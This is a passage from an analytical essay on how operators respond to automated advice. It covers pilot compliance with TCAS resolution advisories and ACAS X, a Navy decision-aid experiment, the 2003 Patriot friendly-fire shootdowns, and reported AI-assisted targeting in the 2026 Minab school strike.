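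Version 7.1 of TCAS still has one confusing order. If an aircraft is descending faster than 2,500 feet a minute and the pilot is slow to obey a Climb RA, TCAS may reverse the RA to "Maintain vertical speed, maintain". Unlike other reversals to a climb or descent, this one doesn't include the word "NOW". A pilot who has just begun to pull up may look at the scale and find the aircraft's vertical speed already in the red band. "Maintain" then seems to mean keeping the present vertical speed, but the pilot has to return to the earlier rate of descent.

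### Nine million flight hours

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is the largest public test of how pilots respond to resolution advisories (RAs). It uses 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. In over nine million flight hours, aircraft received 1,256 initial RAs, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Pilots therefore have hardly any chance to learn from experience how RAs work, unlike the students in the vehicle task, who improved over 150 missions.

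The researchers kept the 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds. They could not score 144 of these, because the radar messages didn't include the vertical-speed limits. For the other 1,032, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed the RA required. Pilots had followed 38 per cent of the RAs and responded too weakly to 24 per cent. In 34 per cent, the aircraft was moving opposite to the required direction.

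IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated the 38 and 34 per cent figures and called the trend alarming. An earlier article on the study, Drozdowski and Michalski's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (2020), explained an opposite response to a Level Off RA as an increase in vertical speed. The later analysis doesn't support that reading, which would mean that pilots were still making the "Adjust vertical speed" mistake on a huge scale.

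### A pilot who does everything right and still fails

The 8-second test does not allow for the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS orders it to level off. If the pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, waiting 5 seconds and then accelerating at 0.25 g, the climb rate falls by about 1,450 feet a minute in the 3 seconds left before the measurement. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, so it fails the test.

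The problem is worse if the order requires a change of direction. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS orders it to climb, then even with a perfect response it would still be descending at about 550 feet a minute after 8 seconds. The test would count this as flying in the opposite direction. After 12 seconds, the aircraft would be climbing at almost 1,400 feet a minute and would pass, because the test allows 300 feet a minute for inaccurate data.

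Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added an adjusted method, which calculates the vertical speed the standard response could have reached. For a Climb RA, the target after 8 seconds is the smaller of V + 3 × 483 − 300 and 1,200 feet a minute, where V is the vertical speed in feet a minute when the RA began. The 3 is the number of seconds left after the reaction time, and the 300 again allows for inaccurate data. A response counts as opposite only if the aircraft changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction.

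| | Strict method, 8 s | Strict method, 12 s | Adjusted method, 8 s | Adjusted method, 12 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Pilots seem to improve greatly between 8 and 12 seconds under the strict method, but not at all under the adjusted method, which expects more of them at 12 seconds than at 8. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the aircraft having had more time to change speed. The measurements at 8 and 12 seconds also cover different sets of RAs, because the later one excludes RAs that ended before 12 seconds.

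The type of RA matters a good deal too. These figures for 8 seconds come from the study's counts, with both directions of Level Off combined:

| | Climb (148) | Descend (122) | Level Off (759) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed, strict method | 22% | 25% | 43% |
| Opposite direction, strict method | 18% | 6% | 42% |
| Followed, adjusted method | 30% | 34% | 63% |
| No response, adjusted method | 24% | 23% | 4% |
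| Opposite direction, adjusted method | 3% | 4% | 0.1% |

The strict method counts 315 of the 759 Level Off RAs as flown in the opposite direction, and the adjusted method counts one. Most of the 315 pilots were slowing their climb or descent but hadn't yet levelled off. This suggests that the new wording has worked, since almost no pilots climbed or descended faster after hearing "Level off". However, the results can't be properly compared with the earlier cases, which came from monitoring without a known total and weren't scored in the same way.

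Climb and Descend RAs are the more serious problem. Pilots followed no more than about a third of them by either method, and by the adjusted method they made no detectable response to almost a quarter.

The page *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* describes a 2022 edition of the guidance that airlines use to check their own crews. The edition has two scoring methods and a tool that applies both. The adjusted method is the fairer measure of pilots, since they shouldn't fail for responding as the system assumes they will. The strict method is still useful to designers because it records what the aircraft was actually doing.

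### Does it matter if pilots don't follow?

A late response leaves less separation between the aircraft, but researchers can't tell from the radar data how much danger this adds. They would have to know how far apart the same two aircraft would have passed without TCAS.

By the strict method, among close encounters with Descend resolution advisories (RAs), the average vertical distance between the aircraft at closest approach was 407 feet when pilots followed the RA (four cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (twelve cases) and 60 feet when they went the opposite way (two cases). The order is what one would expect, but the samples are small.

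For Level Off RAs that told pilots to stop climbing, the pattern was reversed. Aircraft in the "opposite" category passed 872 feet apart on average, and those that followed the RA passed 615 feet apart. TCAS typically issues these RAs when an aircraft is climbing quickly toward its cleared level and another is flying 1,000 feet above that level. If the pilot ignores the RA and levels off as planned, the two pass about 1,000 feet apart anyway, so the larger average does not show that disobeying is safer.

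Changes to an RA are the hardest to judge. In 169 cases, TCAS changed the initial RA and the new one lasted at least 8 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski are particularly concerned that pilots failed to follow over half of the strengthened and reversed RAs. However, only six of the 169 were explicit reversals or increases. Including later Climb and Descend RAs brings the total to 29, and pilots flew 18 of these too weakly or in the opposite direction. That is worrying, but 29 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

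### What radar can't show about causes

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to follow RAs. Radar records the aircraft's movement, but not whether the pilot misheard the order, saw the other aircraft, listened to a controller or reacted slowly.

Even the timing of pilots' responses is uncertain. The radar system updated every 4 seconds, so a resolution advisory may have started a few seconds before the record did, giving pilots more time to respond than the record shows. But the software that smooths radar tracks can be slow to register a change in vertical speed, which makes pilots look slower than they were. Data from aircraft recorders would resolve much of this uncertainty, but airlines seldom share it.

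Visual contact is unlikely to fully explain why pilots don't follow resolution advisories (RAs). The popular explanation is that they see the other aircraft and decide they don't need to manoeuvre. US rules allow crews to disregard an RA if they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can keep clear of it, or if they believe that obeying would endanger the flight. Visual contact is more likely at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. But by the strict method, pilots followed only 4 of 28 Climb RAs and 7 of 40 Descend RAs above 29,000 feet. Thin air may limit how fast an aircraft can climb at that height, but it doesn't explain the weak descents.

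Of the 38 aircraft in level flight when TCAS ordered a climb or descent, 24 (63 per cent) made no detectable response within 8 seconds, compared with 17 per cent of aircraft already climbing or descending. Pilots in steady cruise may be slower to take over from the autopilot or less willing to leave an altitude assigned by a controller, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, received 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. Earlier estimates of how often pilots failed to follow resolution advisories (RAs) ranged from 1 to 35 per cent. A voluntary survey can reveal reasons for these failures that radar data does not show, such as a conflicting instruction from a controller. It is less suited to measuring how common they are, because pilots choose whether to reply and may not realise that they responded too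 slowly.

### Why pilots get an order and almost no reasons

An RA is mostly at level 1 of the transparency levels described earlier. Pilots get the action and its limits, but not the predicted miss distance or the reason TCAS chose a climb over a descent. This is reasonable because pilots have no time to weigh reasons. They also lack the information to check them, because the bearing that the traffic display shows for another aircraft can be off by 5 degrees, and sometimes by more than 30.

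The need to coordinate two aircraft is an even stronger argument for giving an order without reasons. If each crew weighed the reasons, they might both climb or both descend, and the Überlingen collision shows what can happen when one crew follows other advice. Explanation should come before the order, and the traffic advisory partly provides it by showing pilots which aircraft is the problem.

Pilots compare TCAS orders with what they know. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute to a cleared level of 20,000 feet, and another is cruising at 21,000. At 19,600 feet, the first aircraft would reach the other's altitude in 34 seconds if it kept climbing at that rate. TCAS doesn't take the cleared level into account, so it may order the pilot to level off. The pilot knows that the autopilot is about to level off at 20,000 feet, and may well wait for it to do so. Michalski and Drozdowski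 mention a common belief that pilots do this.

Amy Pritchett studied such disagreements in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (1997). Pilots in a flight simulator flew towards parallel runways while an alerting system monitored the neighbouring approach for straying aircraft. In an early test, pilots delayed or altered the ordered manoeuvre in over 40 per cent of cases, and avoided collisions less well as a result. A second experiment found that pilots and the automatic systems used different criteria to judge whether an alert was needed and how best to escape. In a third, pilots reacted more consistently when the display showed the criteria behind the alert.

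Pritchett's results suggest that a display can support an order without giving a chain of reasons, as long as it shows the danger that triggers the alert. For the climbing aircraft, the traffic advisory could come with a line such as "same altitude in 34 seconds at this rate". This would show why the order was coming and the assumption behind it.

This might also backfire, because a pilot who read "at this rate" could decide that the planned level-off had dealt with the problem and ignore the RA. That would be dangerous if the autopilot overshot or the other aircraft began to descend. Parallel approaches also differ from most TCAS encounters, since the two aircraft are close together by design and pilots have time to watch the neighbouring one. It would take a simulator test with ordinary climbs and descents to tell which effect is larger.

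### ACAS X and automatic manoeuvres

TCAS chooses its orders by following rules that engineers wrote by hand. In its successor, ACAS X, the aircraft's computer consults a large table about once a second. To build the table, engineers use a statistical model of how aircraft move and assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts, reversals and other unwanted outcomes. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

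To see how this works, suppose a collision has a penalty of a million points and an alert a penalty of 100. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 10,000 with one, silence costs 1,000 points on average and an alert costs 200, so the system gives the alert. If both chances are ten times smaller, silence costs 100 points and an alert 110, so the system stays silent. (The real penalties and probabilities are far more detailed.)

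The table accounts for uncertainty in the other aircraft's position and speed, so the margin of error directly affects which order is chosen. Pilots still get much the same spoken orders and coloured bands, without the margin or the penalties. The reasons for an order may be harder to give than with TCAS, because an engineer can trace a TCAS order to a rule, whereas an ACAS X order comes from comparing expected penalties over many possible futures.

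The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, removes some known problems. It doesn't use "Maintain vertical speed", so a pilot in the situation described above would hear "Descend, descend NOW". It also warns the crew if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added ACAS X to the international standards from November 2022, and Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL reported that it was still unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

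Better orders don't help much if pilots respond too slowly. On most aircraft, TCAS has no connection to the autopilot. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the RA, or guides a pilot who is flying by hand. Another Airbus function is meant to prevent unnecessary RAs by making the aircraft approach its cleared level more gently.

Automatic flying should largely remove errors caused by the 5-second reaction time, misheard orders and hesitation. The other crew can still act unexpectedly, so the system has to keep checking the resolution advisory (RA). The pilots' task changes from carrying out an order to deciding whether to interrupt it. They have the same few seconds to do this and are given no more reasons for the order than before.

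The radar study can't show how well this works in service, because it doesn't identify which Airbus aircraft had the automatic function. By the adjusted method, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61 per cent of RAs, more than the 54 per cent for the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 but less than the 72 per cent for Embraer regional jets.

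## Air defence and targeting

Air-defence crews often have little more time than pilots to judge a proposal. A crew that accepts a wrong proposal may shoot down an airliner or an allied aircraft, and a crew that rejects a correct one may lose its own ship. The US Navy tested an aid for such decisions in the 1990s, and official inquiries have described what US crews saw before they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Public information about targeting software in the 2026 Iran war is much less certain because it comes mostly from press reports on an unpublished investigation.

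### Opposite mistakes on two ships

In 1987 the commander of the USS *Stark* held fire on an approaching aircraft that seemed harmless, and it attacked, killing many of the crew. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an approaching Iranian airliner that had seemed to its commander to be a threat, killing everyone on board. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to both events.

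An aid that only made officers slower to fire would have helped on the *Vincennes* and done harm on the *Stark*. The officers needed to be better at telling threatening aircraft from harmless ones (sensitivity), and such an aid would only have changed how readily they fired (bias).

Judging whether an aircraft is a threat is hard because the same data fit several explanations. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet. Many aircraft, both harmless and hostile, fly between those heights. A low aircraft that slows down may be aiming a weapon or may have an innocent reason. An officer with complete data would weigh about twelve such variables, and two or three of them alone are not enough to decide.

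Memory errors add to the difficulty. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced teams using the Navy's existing displays in a simulator confused contact 7003 with contact 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learnt later.

The prototype aid addressed these errors one by one. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing, descending or level, and a side view replayed its past range and altitude. The basis for assessment, the panel of evidence and assumptions described earlier, might show that treating an aircraft as a threat assumed it was carrying a weapon. A friendly aircraft nearby could then fly over and look. The assumption is a useful validity condition because the officer can check it.

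### Eight teams in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested the aid on eight expert teams, focusing on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together make a ship's combat decisions. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the aid added. The scenarios presented many contacts in a short time, and many were ambiguous.

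With the aid, teams picked out significantly more of the contacts that five independent experts considered critical. The difference appeared early and midway through the scenarios but not late, when the critical contacts may have been obvious anyway. Teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time. They issued about as many warnings with the aid as without it. This result is hard to interpret because a commander who correctly thinks an aircraft is harmless has good reason not to warn it.

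The teams also talked less, presumably because they could read on the screen what they would otherwise have had to ask. The evidence that they talked less is weaker than it appears. For exchanges of sensor data, the test statistic was 2.16, just above the 2.13 needed for a statistically significant result with 16 independent pairs of runs. But the runs came from only eight teams, and with eight independent pairs the threshold would be 2.36.

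More seriously, the published results don't count attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding such attacks, but the measured gain was in defending against real threats, which the *Stark* failed to do. The case that the aid would prevent another *Vincennes* rests on the officers' opinion.

The experiment also could not separate the effects of the panels. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the aid 66 per cent of the time, mostly to its upper half, which held the quick summaries and the response manager. The lower half held the list of evidence and assumptions, which officers said helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. The quick panels may therefore have produced most of the benefit, which would fit the laboratory results on time pressure.

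The tested version also differed from the later design. It wasn't linked to the map, and it had a panel of coloured squares comparing a contact with known threats. Officers disliked the panel, and the designers dropped it. Officers also asked for a link to the map and for the power to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews' task was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

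On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A symbol on the battery's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the Patriot crew. The system sent the aircraft an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

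The symbol depended on several conditions, and the inquiry found that all of them had failed:

| What the classification assumed | What was true that night | What the crew had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a missile would fly like this | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to its base met them | A missile symbol |
| A friendly aircraft would answer | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode | No reply |
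| Headquarters would know of any friendly aircraft there | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | A radio relay through a nearby battery |

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Lessons Learned*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. This interval differs from the one minute the crew had to decide, but it also suggests that the mistake needed to last only briefly to lead to the aircraft's destruction.

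The Ministry's summary does not mention any display showing how well the track fitted the criteria or what else would fit them. A fuller message might have read: "Fits an anti-radiation missile. Also fits an aircraft descending to Ali Al Salem. No IFF reply, but one set of codes is missing." This takes about six seconds to read at four words a second. Such a message might have saved the Tornado. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting for a real missile to change course could have killed them.

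The Tornado's crew had a similar problem. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed, and the cockpit may not have shown certain power failures. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. This is the clearest call in the published summary for showing someone a failed condition, and it concerns the aircraft rather than the Patriot display.

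According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

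After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor, searching for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

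The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The order was safe only in semi-automatic mode, so a useful warning would have given the order's consequence: "Launchers will fire at once if returned to ready." Explaining why the system had classified the track as a missile might have exposed the false track, but it would not have corrected the director's mistake about the mode.

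Accounts of the loss differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, the crews were firing at a false track and may never have known the jet was there. Better information about the aircraft's speed and height would help in the first case, but in the second the system had to recognise interference.

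### Why the crews believed the screen

The Army's own tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that this knowledge never reached operators' training or procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as rote drills that left little room for judgement.

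Even very accurate software would often have been wrong when it reported a missile in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile symbols would have been wrong.

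The record also differed by type of target. Nine of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against real ballistic missiles. A tenth, against a supposed ballistic missile, led to the loss of the F/A-18. The other was against the Tornado, the only target engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the symbol for that threat was wrong the only time a crew acted on it. These numbers are far too small for a confidence rating, but they show why a general belief that "the system works" was a poor guide, since success against one kind of target was no evidence about the other.

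Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board judged them a poor match for these conditions. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that when the assumptions behind automatic operation stopped being true, the soldiers were in no position to question the sensors. The decision to use automatic mode was also valid only under certain conditions, which commanders could have monitored over days rather than within one minute.

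By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had come to accept that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to query it for evidence that would confirm or contradict a classification. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that better training would be enough, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within a minute.

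### A thousand targets in a day

Patriot crews dealt with one track at a time. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, supports a much larger process, combining satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that US forces used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran war.

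US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because several teams can work in parallel and staff can prepare targets in advance. If 20 teams had shared the work equally over that day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The public figures include neither the number of reviewers nor the number of proposals they rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how much checking took place.

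The evidence about what operators saw is second-hand. Officials told the news agency Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Their account doesn't show what reasons appeared beside each target, or how often staff accepted a target without reading the reasons.

If targeting software gives no warning about old data, operators can't tell whether it checked and found nothing or didn't check at all. The crews who collided over Brazil in 2006 faced the same ambiguity when they received no collision-avoidance order. A targeting system could remove the ambiguity by listing which checks it has and hasn't run, for example "age of imagery: not checked".

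### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that 123 children were killed, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

Investigators found that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and that US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images going back almost a decade showed new walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound, as well as a new playground. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noted some of these changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

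The proposal to strike therefore depended on a condition that had stopped being true years earlier, and at least one person had recorded evidence of this. An explanation drawn only from the main database would have missed the analyst's note and given "Revolutionary Guard facility" as the reason, which was clear but false. Showing the date of the classification might have prompted someone to look again. But Wright and colleagues found that showing the age of a report could undo the benefit of showing the reason, and a planner with hundreds of old records would need to know which ones mattered. A message such as "Classified before the walls and playground appeared; check the latest image" would be more useful, if somebody had connected the two systems.

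Investigators also named causes that had little to do with displays. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the number of staff who worked on protecting civilians.

The role of AI is much less clear. Officials described heavy reliance on it, but the reporting doesn't establish that any AI system chose the school or decided to attack it. Nor does it establish whether Maven or a person first proposed the site, what the display showed about the age of the record, or whether anyone opened a recent image before approving the strike. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and Hindustan Times also relays that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that the company later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag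 inconsistencies. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that the check some staff were counting on was missing or inadequate. The Pentagon had not released its full investigation when these accounts appeared, so they rest on what officials chose to tell reporters.

### Who decides, and who checks

The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

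Critics reply that final authority means little if the operator has no time to use it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can end up approving proposals without scrutiny. It proposes a minimum time for human decisions, with exceptions for defences that must react at once.

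A person may make every final decision and still check very little. Hawley saw this with Patriot, where developers and users treated somebody sitting at the console as nearly enough to meet the requirement for "positive human control".

Fast targeting can still include proper checks. If checking a site takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people, which is a small number for a large military operation. A required minimum of a few seconds before approval would do almost nothing for such a check, although it could help a Patriot crew. The critics' argument is therefore stronger when applied to staffing and preparation time than to the last few seconds before approval.

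### What military policy requires on the screen

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The last two requirements are directly relevant to the F/A-18 case, because the tactical director had lost track of the system's mode.

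The directive doesn't require a weapon to display its confidence, its margin of error or the conditions behind a classification. The symbol for an anti-radiation missile was readily understandable but wrong. The directive covers weapon systems, so software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets but doesn't fire at them, seems to fall largely outside it.

British and NATO policies are less specific. The UK's 2022 policy on military AI requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires developers to design for that understanding. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, call for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". Neither text defines what is appropriate for an officer with one minute to decide, or lists what must appear on the display. The FAA's civil standard is more concrete because it recommends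 that an aid indicate how certain its output is.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require proof that an AI system is explainable before the Pentagon buys it, along with a document listing the system's known failures and suitable uses. Such a document could have recorded Patriot's tendency to misclassify tracks. However, it would be written for buyers and trainers, and would help crews only if the information reached their training or their screens, which the Army failed to ensure before 2003.

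### What an incident can prove

A single incident can refute a general claim. The Tornado shootdown shows that Patriot can mistake an aircraft for a missile, and the F/A-18 shootdown shows that putting launchers on standby does not guarantee a second look. If the reported findings are right, Minab shows that one analyst's note can fail to reach the people who approve a strike.

Incidents are much weaker evidence about rates. The two losses in 2003 made up 18 per cent of the 11 US Patriot engagements, a figure that helped to prompt the Army's study of its crews. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent, even if the engagements were independent. The record also leaves out occasions when a crew doubted a false classification and held fire, because these rarely lead to a public inquiry.

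The Defense Science Board warned that the friendly-fire incidents involved complex chains of failures, often with too little data to establish exact causes. The same events have led to quite different lessons. Central Command stressed a faulty IFF, Hawley stressed training and unwarranted trust, and *Machine Failing* (2024) cites both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot losses as evidence of flaws in how the military buys and develops software. These accounts are compatible, but none shows that a better explanation on the screen would have changed the outcome.

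Hindsight makes this worse. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Army's board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair because the board, unlike the director, knew which evidence mattered. Anyone who now writes the perfect warning for the Tornado or for Minab also knows which evidence mattered.

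Such warnings could be tested in a simulator. Crews would see the same tracks with and without the conditions behind each classification, and researchers would count both the friendly aircraft destroyed and the real missiles missed. The Navy's experiment came close to this design, but only the defensive half of the results was published. A Patriot version would need many real attacks among the false ones, because a message that makes the crew wait could save a Tornado but could also get the crew killed when the missile is real.
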